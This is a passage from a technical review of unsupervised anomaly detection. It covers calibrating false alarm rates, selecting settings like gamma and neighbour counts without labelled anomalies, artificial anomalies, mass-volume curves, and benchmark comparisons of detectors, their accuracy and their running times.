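If a sensor's normal readings are Gaussian, a detector that flags everything more than 1.96 standard deviations from their average has a false alarm rate of 5%. The same calibration data are compatible with very different detection rates, depending on the fault. The detector flags 98% of faulty readings if the fault shifts them upwards by four standard deviations, 17% if the shift is one standard deviation, and none if the sensor sticks at its average value.

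A detector that scores every reading with a random number has valid conformal p-values, but at a false alarm rate of 5% it detects only 5% of anomalies. Hennhöfer and Preisach conclude that normal data alone cannot identify AUROC or the detection rate at a given threshold. Michau and Fink make the same observation about training a neural network on healthy turbines only.

The detection rate can be estimated by making an assumption about the anomalies. If faults are equally likely anywhere within ten standard deviations of the average, the accepted interval covers 3.92 of the 20 standard deviations in that range, and the detection rate is about 80%. Minimum-volume sets rely on the same assumption, and the 80% is only as reliable as that assumption. Normal data can still be used to rule out a design, because the engineers can check before training any detector whether n, m and α would allow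 them to find the expected number of anomalies.

### Base rates, review budgets and known faults

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its detection rate is good. Suppose that 10,000 readings include 10 anomalies, and that the detector has a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%. It raises 9,990 × 1% ≈ 100 false alarms and 8 true ones, so only 7% of its alarms are true. For half of the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.08%.

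An FDR target of 10% is stricter still. If eight of the anomalies score below every calibration point, each needs a p-value of at most 0.1 × 8/10,000, so the calibration set must have at least 12,499 points.

Engineers who can inspect only 20 readings a day can inspect the 20 with the lowest scores instead of choosing a false alarm rate. They can then use the p-values to estimate what share of the inspections will find nothing. If the twentieth-lowest of 10,000 readings has a p-value of 0.0005, about five normal readings would score that low by chance, so about a quarter of the inspections will find nothing. If its p-value were 0.002, chance alone would produce about 20 readings with scores that low. On days with no faults, the engineers would still inspect 20 readings.

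A few labelled anomalies allow a first estimate of the detection rate. If the threshold catches 8 of 10 known faults, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. The known faults may also differ from future ones, perhaps because they were the easiest to notice. They are still useful for spotting a threshold that is far too strict.

With such estimates, the engineers can also weigh the cost of false alarms against that of missed anomalies. Suppose that raising the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% increases the detection rate from 60% to 80%. In the 10,000 readings, this adds 90 false alarms and catches two more anomalies. The higher rate is worthwhile only if a missed anomaly costs more than 45 unnecessary inspections, which may well be true for a pump whose failure would stop a factory.

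## How can kernel width, neighbour count and other settings be chosen without anomalies?

Engineers can use a calibration set to give any detector the false alarm rate they want. How many faults the detector then catches depends on its settings, such as `gamma` or the number of neighbours. For an ordinary classifier, users choose settings by cross-validation. They train it on part of the data with each candidate setting and keep the setting that gives the fewest errors on the rest.

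An anomaly detector makes two kinds of error, which Marques, Swersky and colleagues (2023), in *On the evaluation of outlier detection and one-class classification*, combine as

error = β × (false alarm rate) + (1 − β) × (share of anomalies accepted)

where β, between 0 and 1, weights one error against the other. Held-out normal data give the false alarm rate but contain no information about the second term. A detector that accepts everything never raises a false alarm, so cross-validation on normal data alone would choose it, or the loosest candidate on offer. Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. If every candidate gets a threshold with a 5% target, they all have a false alarm rate of about 5%, and there is no difference left to choose by.

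Tax and Duin (2001) explain that examples of a single class support the boundary from one side only, which makes it hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit. Burnaev, Erofeev and Smolyakov (2017), in *Model Selection for Anomaly Detection*, make the same point about choosing a kernel. Every method for choosing settings therefore needs an assumption about the anomalies or experience from other datasets.

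### How much the settings matter

A poor `gamma` can reverse a detector's ranking. Suppose that a standardised sensor reads about −1 in one operating mode and about +1 in the other, equally often and with little variation within each mode. A one-class SVM then divides its weight equally between the modes, and a reading x scores

½ exp(−gamma × (x + 1)²) + ½ exp(−gamma × (x − 1)²)

With gamma = 1, normal readings score 0.51 and a fault that produces a reading of 0 scores 0.37, so the AUROC for such faults is 1. With gamma = 0.125, normal readings score 0.80 and the fault scores 0.88, so the AUROC is 0.

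Real data show the same sensitivity. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* describes a comparison by Soenen and colleagues (2021) of six detectors on 16 datasets, in which the one-class SVM did worst unless they tuned it on labelled data. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that another kernel method works poorly when gamma is too large or too small.

Small changes in the number of neighbours matter less. *Meta-classification of one-class classification models using ranking correlation and nearest neighbor* (2026) tests whether a program can identify a detector's settings by comparing it with other trained detectors. The program identified the kernel of a one-class SVM, out of four types, 94% of the time. It identified the number of neighbours in local outlier factor, out of the nine values from 3 to 11, only 3% of the time. Guessing would have been right 11%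 of the time, so the program probably tended to confuse each detector with one whose setting was slightly different. Larger changes do matter when the training data contain anomalies. In the earlier example of 20 clumped faults, the detector missed the faults with 20 neighbours and flagged them with 35.

The number of trees in an isolation forest is the easiest setting to choose, because extra trees only average out random error. Engineers can train two forests with different random seeds and add trees to both until they rank the readings in nearly the same order. This test does not work for the subsample size, because changing it changes what the trees measure.

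The isolation kernel, a related method that compares points using many random partitions of the data space, shows the same difference between the two settings. In *Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel* (2025), the AUROC on a set of text messages rose from 0.77 to 0.90 as the number of cells per partition grew from 16 to 256. When the number of partitions was varied from 100 to 500, the AUROC stayed between 0.755 and 0.769.

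Feature scaling is also a setting for every detector that uses distances, including the one-class SVM, local outlier factor and nearest neighbours. Standardising gives each sensor equal weight, which isn't always right. Between two normal readings with d independent standardised Gaussian features, the squared distance averages 2d. A fault that shifts one sensor by five standard deviations adds 25 to that average. With two sensors, the average rises from 4 to 29. With 100 sensors, it rises from 200 to 225, and the increase is smaller than the standard deviation of the squared distance between normal readings, which is 28, so the fault is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Leaving out sensors that cannot show the fault may then help more than any choice of `gamma`.

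### Rules of thumb for gamma

Scikit-learn's default, `gamma='scale'`, depends on the variance of the whole table and equals 1/d for d standardised features. Another common rule starts from the median distance m between pairs of training points:

gamma = 1 / (2m²)

Half of all pairs then have a similarity above exp(−½) = 0.61. Some authors leave out the 2, which doubles gamma.

On standardised Gaussian data, the median rule gives a wider kernel than the default, `'scale'`. With two independent features, m² is 2.77, so gamma is 0.18 rather than 0.5. With many features, the median rule's gamma approaches 1/(4d), a quarter of the default.

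Both rules set gamma from the overall spread of the data, so they can fail when normal data have several modes. In the two-mode example, slightly more than half of all pairs join different modes, so the median distance is close to 2 and gamma is close to 0.125, the value with an AUROC of 0. The default gamma is 1, which works. But if the engineers add nine sensors unrelated to the operating mode, the default falls to 0.1, and a fault at 0 scores about 8% higher than a normal reading with the same values on the other nine sensors.

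Selection methods start from a list of candidate values. Marques and colleagues try 25 kernel widths, from the smallest distance between nearest neighbours to the largest distance in the dataset.

### The tightest boundary that normal data allow

Tax and Müller (2004), in *A Consistency-Based Model Selection for One-Class Classification*, make the detector more complex until it becomes inconsistent on normal data, meaning that it rejects more held-out normal points than it should. They keep the most complex detector that is still consistent. Gautam, Tiwari and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Online Learning with Regularized Kernel for One-class Classification*, give the limit on the held-out rejection rate as

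eta + s × √(eta × (1 − eta) / M)

Here eta is the share of normal data the detector is meant to reject, M is the number of held-out points and s is the number of standard deviations allowed for chance. *On The Construction of Extreme Learning Machine* (2017) uses the same rule with a bound of two standard deviations.

With eta = 0.05, M = 200 and s = 2, the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95/200) = 0.0154 and the limit is 0.05 + 2 × 0.0154, or about 8.1%. For a one-class SVM, the engineers would set `nu` to 0.05, start with a small `gamma` and increase it step by step. They would keep the last value at which the detector rejects at most 16 of the 200 held-out readings.

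With 200 points, a detector whose true rejection rate is 5% fails this test 2.4% of the time, but one with a true rate of 8% passes more than half the time, so the test reliably detects only clear overfitting. With 2,000 points the limit falls to 6.0%. The detector for handwritten zeros described earlier, with `nu` at 5%, rejected 9% of 359 new zeros. The limit for 359 points is 7.3%, so under this rule the kernel should have been wider.

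The method assumes that a tighter boundary is better as long as it doesn't reject too many normal points. It also needs settings that raise the held-out rejection rate when they make the boundary too tight, as a large `gamma` does. With a large training set and `contamination=0.05`, local outlier factor rejects about 5% of new normal points for almost any number of neighbours, so nearly every candidate passes.

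The held-out points for this test cannot also be used for calibration, because the scoring rule would then depend on the calibration points and the conformal guarantee would no longer hold.

### Artificial anomalies

Tax and Duin, in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, use random points in place of the missing anomalies. They fit the smallest ball around the training data and spread the points evenly inside it. The share of these points that a detector accepts is an estimate of how often it would accept an anomaly. Cross-validation on normal data gives the rate at which it rejects normal points. *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (2020) describes a grid search of this kind for a one-class SVM. It tries three values of `nu` with nine kernel parameters from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴ and keeps the combination with the smallest error at β = 0.5.

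The result depends on how far the artificial anomalies reach. Suppose that a sensor's normal readings are Gaussian and the detector accepts an interval around their average. For β = 0.5, the interval with the smallest error is:

| Range of the artificial anomalies, in standard deviations | Best interval | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ±3.2 (the range of about 1,000 training readings) | ±1.4 | 17% |
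| ±10 | ±2.0 | 4% |
| ±100 | ±3.0 | 0.3% |

The normal data are the same in all three rows. When the anomalies are spread over a wider area, they are easier to reject, so the best boundary is looser.

When there are many features, the artificial anomalies can also miss the accepted region entirely. A ball with half the radius of the enclosing ball fills 25% of its volume in two dimensions but only about a millionth in 20. If a detector accepts a region of that size, probably none of 100,000 artificial anomalies will fall inside it. The estimated second error is then zero for almost every setting, so the criterion again depends only on the false alarm rate. Marques and colleagues give 15 to 20 features as the limit for 100,000 points.

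Other methods place the artificial points closer to the normal data:

- Self-adaptive data shifting finds the training points at the edge of the data and moves them outwards, in the direction of falling density, to create anomalies. It moves all the training points inwards to create normal test points, so it needs no cross-validation.
- Perturbation adds Gaussian noise to every reading and treats the results as anomalies. Many noisy copies of central readings still look ordinary, so the method penalises detectors for accepting points that they should accept.

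Marques and colleagues compared these three methods on 14 detectors. They made 200 datasets from 50 sources, treating one class in each dataset as normal and the rest as anomalies, and repeated every experiment 30 times. Data shifting usually gave the best settings and uniform anomalies usually the worst. SVDD, the version of the one-class SVM that fits a ball around the data, was in the leading group when its settings were tuned on labelled anomalies. It stayed there with data shifting but was among the worst detectors with either of the other two methods.

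Only 13 of the datasets have more than 600 rows. The anomalies are also related objects, such as another type of vehicle, so they probably lie close to the normal data. This favours a method that puts its artificial anomalies at the edge of the normal data. The methods might rank differently on faults that lie far from the normal readings.

### Mass-volume curves

Minimum-volume sets lead to a criterion that needs no artificial labels. *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?* (2016) scores a detector by the volume it must accept in order to hold a share α of normal data:

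MV(α) = smallest volume of {x : s(x) ≥ u} for which P(s(x) ≥ u) ≥ α

A good detector has a low curve, and the area under it for α between 0.9 and 0.999 summarises the part that matters for rare alarms. The related excess-mass curve charges a price t per unit of volume:

EM(t) = largest value of P(s(x) ≥ u) − t × volume of {x : s(x) ≥ u}

Here higher is better.

Suppose a sensor's readings have two equally common modes, at 0 and 10, each Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that follows the density can cover 95% of the readings with two intervals totalling 7.8 in length. A detector that accepts a single interval, as `EllipticEnvelope` does, needs a length of 13.3. If faults are equally likely anywhere in a range of length 30, the first detector misses 26% of them and the second 44%. For this reason, *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* compares the mass-volume curve to the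 ROC curve that labelled data would give.

The share α must be estimated on held-out data. Otherwise the earlier one-class SVM with gamma = 10, which rejects almost every new reading, would get a nearly perfect curve because it fits its three training readings so tightly. The volume is usually estimated from random points too, so the limit on the number of features also applies here. According to *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?*, people who test detectors on uniform anomalies often use too few of them, which makes the results look too good.

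### Do these criteria beat a random choice?

In *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues trained 297 models on each of 39 datasets, each model being one of eight detectors with one combination of settings. They then used seven families of criteria to choose a model without labels and measured the chosen model's average precision.

Some criteria evaluate each model on its own. These include mass-volume and excess-mass curves, measures of how well the scores separate into two clusters, and IREOS, which measures how easily a separate classifier can isolate the points that a model scores as abnormal. Other criteria favour models that agree with each other. Model centrality picks the model whose ranking is, on average, most similar to the other models' rankings, and HITS gives more weight to models that agree with other highly weighted models.

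The last column of the table gives the rank, among all 297 models, of the best one whose difference from the chosen model was not statistically significant.

| How the model was chosen | Mean average precision | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 297 | 0.342 | 144th best |
| Excess mass | 0.322 | 115th best |
| IREOS | 0.335 | 99th best |
| Cluster separation (Xie–Beni index) | 0.354 | 127th best |
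| HITS | 0.397 | 95th best |
| Model centrality | 0.404 | 82nd best |
| Isolation forest with random settings | 0.399 | 84th best |

None of the criteria that judge each model on its own, including the mass-volume curve, did significantly better than a random choice. The consensus criteria did, but none beat a single isolation forest, and they require training every model in the pool first. IREOS took more than 16 days on the largest dataset, which has about 50,000 rows.

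Another detector family did better than the isolation forest on 28 of the 39 datasets, so the forest is not the best possible choice. Ma and colleagues sometimes call their baseline the default forest, but it is the average over 81 settings. None of those settings gives the trees all the features, whereas scikit-learn's default does.

The study's results may also not carry over to the pump, for two reasons. The training data contained the anomalies, whose share ranged from 0.2% to 46%, so the criteria might do better on clean data. The one-class SVMs in the pool differed in `nu` and kernel type but not in `gamma`, so the results don't show whether a mass-volume curve can choose `gamma` from clean data.

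### Experience from other datasets

Meta-learning uses results from labelled datasets instead of assumptions about anomalies. MetaOD, the method in *Automating Outlier Detection via Meta-Learning* (2020), computes statistics for a new dataset, finds similar past datasets and selects a model that worked well on them. It takes less than a second on most datasets, without training any candidate models. On two collections of datasets, it did significantly better than several popular detectors. The method in *Toward Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2022) instead learns from past datasets to predict a trained model's performance from internal signals that need no labels. It then uses these predictions to guide the search on the new dataset.

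Both methods work only if the new task resembles some of the past ones. Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) argue in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* that averages over very different datasets can hide what works for a particular application. They propose grouping applications by properties such as the type and share of anomalies and the number of features.

In *PyOD 2*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2024) use a large language model to choose a detector. They first extract each detector's strengths and weaknesses from its paper and code. The software then computes statistics of the dataset, such as its number of features and skewness, and the language model turns them into descriptive tags. A score for how well each detector's strengths match the tags narrows the list, and the language model picks one detector and explains why.

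They tested this with ten neural-network detectors on 17 datasets and ranked five approaches by AUROC on each dataset. The language model had an average rank of 2.41, or 2.47 when it also received notes from the user. An autoencoder, which compresses readings and flags those it cannot reconstruct, averaged 2.65 without any selection. LUNAR averaged 3.41, and the average of all ten detectors had an average rank of 4.06.

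The lead over the autoencoder is only four places in total across the 17 datasets, which could easily be chance. The comparison also had no isolation forest or nearest-neighbour detector, so we can't tell from it whether the language model would pass the test that Ma and colleagues' criteria failed.

More recent work has made progress mainly where extra information exists. In *How to pick the best anomaly detector?*, Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues (2025) propose ARGOS, a measure for particle-physics classifiers that learn from weak labels. It selected sensitive detectors more reliably than the usual classification loss. For machine sounds, *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) still calls selection without labels an open problem and cites a failed experiment with substitute validation data.

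### Averaging over settings

Engineers can avoid the choice by training a detector with many settings and combining the results. Raw scores have different scales, so it is safer to combine ranks. Marques and colleagues give each point the sum

Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

over all detectors, where rank 1 is the most abnormal point. A point ranked 10th by three detectors gets 0.0429, slightly more than one ranked 1st, 3rd and 40th, which gets 0.0423. Agreement can therefore outweigh one extreme rank.

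Combining all 14 detectors gave a mean AUROC of 0.87, the same as the best single detector, a mixture of Gaussians. The combination was more reliable, with an AUROC below 0.7 on three datasets, compared with six each for the Gaussian mixture and SVDD. Keeping only the detectors with an above-average AUROC raised the mean to 0.89. Both figures are optimistic because the individual detectors' settings were chosen using labelled anomalies. When Marques and colleagues instead used artificial anomalies to choose the settings and which detectors to combine, the combination still ranked in the leading group with all three selection methods.

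Neural-network detectors have more settings, so they may gain more from averaging. *Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Deep Outlier Detection* reports that the accuracy of more than 35,000 trained models depended strongly on their settings, and introduces ROBOD, which combines models with different settings. According to Ma and colleagues, ROBOD is much less sensitive to its two choices, the number of models and the range of settings. But in an experiment by Ma and colleagues, the combined ranking from HITS had a mean average precision of 0.401, almost the same as the isolation forest's 0.399.

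Physicists who test whole samples for unexpected signals average over kernel widths for the same reason. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) finds that no width can be identified as best in advance, and reports the average over all widths alongside the result for the best width. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) describes combined tests whose sensitivity is more even across kinds of signal. A test tuned to one signal can still be more sensitive to it.

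For the pump, the engineers could train one-class SVMs with ten values of `gamma` between the extremes set by the pairwise distances. They should compare each reading's score with the scores of a fixed set of held-out normal readings, because ranking within a batch would make the result depend on the other readings in the batch. For each detector, the share of held-out readings that score at or below the new reading is a p-value. This puts all ten detectors on the same scale, and the average of the ten p-values is the combined score. Its threshold has to come from a separate calibration set, because the average is not a valid p-value, so flagging averages below 5% may not give a false alarm rate of 5%.

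## Which detector is most accurate, and what does it cost in time?

ADBench (Han et al., 2022), the best-known comparison of detectors, tested 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. It ranked the 14 unsupervised detectors, which trained on data that included anomalies, by AUROC on each dataset. No detector had an average rank better than the rest by a statistically significant margin.

CBLOF, the clustering method, did best on average. Two neural networks, Deep SVDD and DAGMM, did worse than older, simpler methods. Han and colleagues attribute this to the networks' many settings, which are hard to tune without labels.

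### Which detector suits which anomalies

An average over 57 datasets hides a lot, because most real datasets mix several kinds of anomaly. Han and colleagues therefore built datasets that each contain a single kind. They fitted a statistical model to the normal rows of a real dataset, discarded its anomalies, and generated new normal rows and new anomalies:

| Kind of anomaly | How they generated it | Best unsupervised detector |
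|---|---|---|
| Local | Drawn around the normal clusters with five times the covariance | LOF |
| Global | Spread evenly over a range slightly wider than the data | Nearest neighbours |
| Dependency | Realistic values in each feature, but with no relation between features | Nearest neighbours, then LOF |
| Clustered | Drawn from the normal clusters after multiplying their centres by five | One-class SVM |

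The earlier pump reading with high vibration and a cool bearing is a dependency anomaly. It lies in an empty area, so its nearest neighbours are far away.

Some of these results are almost true by definition, since LOF was designed to find points that deviate from their neighbourhood. Even so, knowing the kind of anomaly helped more than having labels for some of the anomalies. On local, global and dependency anomalies, most methods that learned from labelled examples did worse than the best unsupervised detector. Labels helped more with clustered anomalies, because a few examples are enough to show what the others look like.

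LOF did poorly on clustered anomalies, and neighbour-based methods failed badly on them in a small test by Szalai and Horváth. The anomalies in their dataset form one tight cluster, and the detectors were trained on all the points. The isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.956, LOF 0.365 and nearest neighbours 0.002. As described earlier, neighbour-based methods fail this way when a cluster of anomalies has more points than the number of neighbours the detector uses.

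Real anomalies fall into similar groups. Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*, compared 33 detectors on 52 datasets. They found that nearest neighbours did best on one group of datasets, which had mostly local anomalies, and the extended isolation forest did best on another, which had mostly global ones. They concluded that these two detectors are enough for most purposes. Their result for global anomalies differs from that of Han and colleagues, possibly because real global anomalies are often clustered rather than spread evenly.

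### Irrelevant features

Han and colleagues also added columns of random noise, up to half the number of real features. Each noise column's values fell within the range of a real feature. The AUROC of unsupervised detectors fell by up to 10%. Supervised methods lost at most 5%, because they can use labels to learn which columns matter.

This is an easier test than a plant where one sensor in 100 shows the fault. The Speech dataset, with 400 features and 61 anomalies, is harder. In Szalai and Horváth's tests, AUROCs on it ranged from 0.46 to 0.51, so no detector did noticeably better than guessing.

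### The comparisons of 2026

Three groups have since repeated parts of the comparison on datasets from ADBench. *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (Marszałek, Kuśmierczyk and Śmieja, 2026) used 38 datasets with at most 50 features. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 47, leaving out those made from images and text. Szalai and Horváth ran the slower detectors only on datasets with at most 20,000 rows and 500 features. The table gives the mean AUROC.

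| Comparison | Training data | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | LOF | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marszałek and colleagues | Clean | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.839 | 0.884 |
| Yi and colleagues | Clean | 0.798 | 0.796 | – | 0.863 (the variant DTE-NP) |
| Marszałek and colleagues | With anomalies | 0.777 | 0.718 | 0.629 | – |
| Szalai and Horváth | With anomalies | 0.756 | 0.734 | 0.648 | 0.748 |

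With clean training data, nearest neighbours had a higher AUROC than the isolation forest by about 0.06 in both studies, and they scored higher on 32 of the 38 datasets in the study by Marszałek and colleagues. When the training data contain anomalies, the isolation forest matches or slightly beats nearest neighbours. LOF changes the most, falling from second of the four detectors with clean data to last by a wide margin.

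On Pendigits, a dataset of handwritten digits with 156 anomalies among 6,870 rows, the ranking reverses when the training data contains anomalies. Trained on clean data, nearest neighbours scored 0.999 and the isolation forest 0.975. When Szalai and Horváth left the anomalies in the training data, nearest neighbours scored 0.761 and the isolation forest 0.942. Nearest neighbours probably did worse because the anomalies lie close enough together to be one another's neighbours.

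The isolation forest also has a weakness that AUROC doesn't show. In the clean-data tests by Yi and colleagues, it was level with the one-class SVM on AUROC, but its average precision was 0.493, compared with 0.550 for the SVM and 0.655 for the nearest-neighbour variant. Average precision depends mostly on the top of the ranking, where the alarms are. In the same tests, a kernel density estimate, which gives every training point equal weight, had an AUROC of 0.842 against the one-class SVM's 0.796, so the SVM's uneven weights did not improve accuracy at default settings.

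### How the order reverses between two datasets

Detectors can rank in almost any order on a single dataset. *Revisiting Energy-Based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Niimi, 2026) tested the same detectors on two datasets, again with only normal rows for training. Bank Marketing describes 45,211 customers of a Portuguese bank, and the "anomalies" are the 11.7% who took out a term deposit. The other, NSL-KDD, contains network connections. Niimi kept the normal ones and the denial-of-service attacks, then removed attacks until they made up 10% of the rows.

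| Detector | AUROC, Bank Marketing | AUROC, NSL-KDD | Average precision, Bank Marketing | Average precision, NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.659 | 0.767 | 0.205 | 0.266 |
| Isolation forest | 0.617 | 0.964 | 0.164 | 0.702 |
| One-class SVM | 0.607 | 0.983 | 0.178 | 0.960 |

LOF is the best of the three on Bank Marketing and the worst on NSL-KDD, and the reverse is true of the one-class SVM. Bank Marketing is probably harder overall because people who open a deposit account are ordinary customers, while a flood of attack connections differs from normal traffic in many features at once.

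LOF's poor result on NSL-KDD may come from how the data was prepared. Niimi converted every category into 0/1 columns and every numerical feature into about five bins. Many connections then become exact duplicates, and LOF is unreliable when a point has more duplicates than the number of neighbours it uses. Binning also puts huge values in the same bin as moderately high ones, so all the detectors lose information about extremes.

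On NSL-KDD, the one-class SVM's AUROC is only 0.019 higher than the isolation forest's, but its average precision is 0.258 higher. The data has 67,343 normal rows and 7,483 attacks, so each additional percentage point in the false-positive rate adds 673 normal rows to inspect.

Niimi's paper is mainly about an energy-based model, a neural network that scores how poorly each row fits what it has learned. It did about as well as an autoencoder on Bank Marketing (0.713 and 0.731) and slightly better on NSL-KDD (0.995 and 0.993). Both beat the three detectors in the table. However, the neural networks trained on about 90% of the normal rows and the classical detectors on only 8,000, because the one-class SVM is slow. The smaller training set makes little difference to an isolation forest, which uses small subsamples, but it may have made LOF and the SVM less accurate.

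### Neural networks and other new detectors

Neural detectors have improved since 2022, but mostly to the level of nearest neighbours. In the clean-data tests by Yi and colleagues, Deep SVDD had a mean AUROC of 0.748, still behind the isolation forest, and an autoencoder reached 0.829. The best trained networks were DenoiserAD, which learns to remove noise from normal rows, with 0.863, and LUNAR, with 0.859. The nearest-neighbour variant also scored 0.863, without training a network. LUNAR had the best average precision, 0.680 against 0.655, but it too starts from the distances to the nearest neighbours.

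TACTIC and ICLAD are in-context models, which learn once from synthetic tables and then score new ones without further training. Both are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. ICLAD's training run took about 220 hours of GPU time. Wei and Armanfard found that ICLAD had the highest mean AUROC across all 57 datasets after clean training, though its lead over the nearest-neighbour variant was not statistically significant.

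TACTIC gives each row a probability of being an anomaly, so the user needs no separate threshold. Marszałek and colleagues trained it on synthetic tables. In 70% of them the anomalies are whole classes from an artificial classification problem, and in the other 30% they are local, global or clustered anomalies like those in ADBench. Leaving out the class-based anomalies lowered TACTIC's mean AUROC on clean data from 0.904 to 0.760, while leaving out the ADBench-style ones lowered it only to 0.880.

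The 0.904 is the highest mean in Marszałek and colleagues' clean-data comparison, 0.020 above nearest neighbours. Much of that lead seems to come from very small datasets. They followed ADBench's procedure, which enlarges datasets of fewer than 1,000 rows by duplicating rows. The Hepatitis dataset has 80 rows, so each would appear about 12 times after enlargement to 1,000. If this happens before the split into training and test data, nearly every normal test row has exact copies in the training set and the anomalies have none, so a detector only has to recognise copies.

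The Hepatitis results fit this explanation. TACTIC and nearest neighbours both scored above 0.99 when trained on clean data. When the training data contained anomalies, and so probably copies of the test anomalies too, TACTIC scored 0.784 and nearest neighbours 0.511. Szalai and Horváth got 0.722 for nearest neighbours on the same dataset.

On the 26 of 38 datasets with at least 1,000 rows, the published AUROCs average 0.874 for TACTIC, 0.868 for nearest neighbours, 0.842 for LOF, 0.811 for the isolation forest and 0.757 for the one-class SVM. TACTIC's lead over nearest neighbours shrinks to 0.006 on these larger datasets, but nearest neighbours keep most of their lead over the isolation forest. TACTIC's advantage is clearer when the training data is contaminated, with a mean AUROC of 0.806 against 0.777 for the isolation forest.

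**Untrained networks.** PRISM, the method of Yi and colleagues, uses a neural network whose weights stay at their random starting values:

1. Standardise the features.
2. Multiply each row by a random matrix to get 512 new features.
3. Normalise half of the new features within each row and the other half across rows.
4. Keep positive values as they are and multiply negative ones by 0.01.
5. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from the average of the normal training rows.

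The method is therefore close to `EllipticEnvelope` without its robust estimate, applied to randomly bent features. The bend in step 4 is essential because an invertible linear transformation, even a random one, would leave the Mahalanobis distance unchanged. Bending the features lets an ellipse in the new space correspond to a more complicated region in the original one.

PRISM had the highest mean AUROC of the 15 detectors tested, at 0.864, but its 0.001 lead over the nearest-neighbour variant was not significant. Its average precision of 0.659 was second to LUNAR's.

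In the earlier comparison, RIFT, the spanning-tree method of Szalai and Horváth, had nearly the same AUROC as the isolation forest. On the smaller datasets, the exact version of RIFT had a mean AUROC of 0.753 and the isolation forest 0.756. On all the datasets, including the large ones, RIFT with subsamples had 0.7634 and the isolation forest 0.7632. With different random seeds, the AUROC varied by about 2% for the isolation forest and about 0.1% for RIFT with subsamples.

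TACTIC, ICLAD and PRISM each have the highest mean AUROC in the paper that introduced it, which is unsurprising because the developers of a new method choose the datasets, the competitors and the competitors' settings. Yi and colleagues chose PRISM's settings using three of the 47 test datasets, but ran the other detectors with default or recommended settings. Wei and Armanfard were more careful and used seven datasets from outside ADBench to develop ICLAD.

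Results from other groups are a better guide. TCCM, a neural method from 2025, scored 0.830 in clean-data tests by Marszałek and colleagues, behind LOF and nearest neighbours, and 0.847 in those by Yi and colleagues, again behind nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours rank near the top in every clean-data comparison on ADBench, including those by researchers promoting other methods.

### What a few labels add

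Labelled anomalies can improve accuracy more than a change of detector. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 36 algorithms on 61 datasets. On tabular data, the unsupervised detectors had a median average precision of 0.365. DevNet, a neural network designed to learn from few labelled anomalies, reached 0.555 with labels for 1% of the anomalies in the training data. CatBoost, a standard classifier made of decision trees, reached 0.715 with 10% labelled. But XGBoost, a similar classifier, reached only 0.241 with 1% labelled, so a classifier trained on few labels can do worse than unsupervised detectors.

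These gains depend on future anomalies resembling the labelled ones. Yao and colleagues also replaced some of the test anomalies with kinds that were missing from the training labels. Where the labelled anomalies lay far from the normal data, DevNet and similar methods led at first, but their average precision fell sharply as the share of new kinds grew. In plots, DevNet's scores are high only in narrow regions around the known anomalies. Labelled pump faults therefore help engineers find the same faults again, but the engineers still need a novelty detector for new ones.

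### Running time

Szalai and Horváth also timed each detector, mostly with PyOD's default settings. The table gives the times in seconds. They left out the three slower detectors for datasets above 20,000 rows.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | LOF | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 3,772 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Annthyroid | 7,200 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
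| Mammography | 11,183 | 6 | 0.13 | 2.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Magic gamma | 19,020 | 10 | 0.19 | 7.63 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Speech | 3,686 | 400 | 0.10 | 4.66 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Donors | 619,326 | 10 | 3.23 | – | – | – |

Magic gamma has five times as many rows as Thyroid. The one-class SVM takes 34 times as long on it, a little more than the square of the increase in rows, and the isolation forest takes twice as long. If the SVM's time keeps growing with the square of the number of rows, it would take about 40 seconds on the month of pump data and more than six hours on the two-year archive. The isolation forest would take about five seconds on the archive. So a one-class SVM is practical for the healthy month, but the archive needs the linear version or a subsample.

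Nearest neighbours and LOF are faster than the isolation forest on small tables with few features, because a search tree can skip most of the training rows. This stops working with many features. Speech has about as many rows as Thyroid but 400 features instead of 6, and nearest neighbours take 28 times as long on it. The isolation forest takes about the same time on both, since each split uses a single feature.

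Computing histogram scores is even faster, taking 0.13 seconds for the 619,326 rows of Donors. Han and colleagues also found that HBOS, COPOD and ECOD were among the fastest detectors because they treat each feature separately. RIFT with subsamples took two to four times as long as the isolation forest on tables with few features. On a table with 299,285 rows and 500 features, RIFT took 50 seconds and the isolation forest took 1.4.

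For a detector in daily use, the time to score a new reading can matter more than the time to fit the detector. Yi and colleagues measured both on the 47 datasets. On a CPU, PRISM scored test rows 18 to 156 times faster than the nearest-neighbour and kernel detectors, which compare each row with stored training rows. It also fitted 38 to 6,824 times faster than the trained neural networks, even though those ran on a GPU. On a GPU, PRISM fitted another 7.4 times faster and scored another 21.6 times faster.

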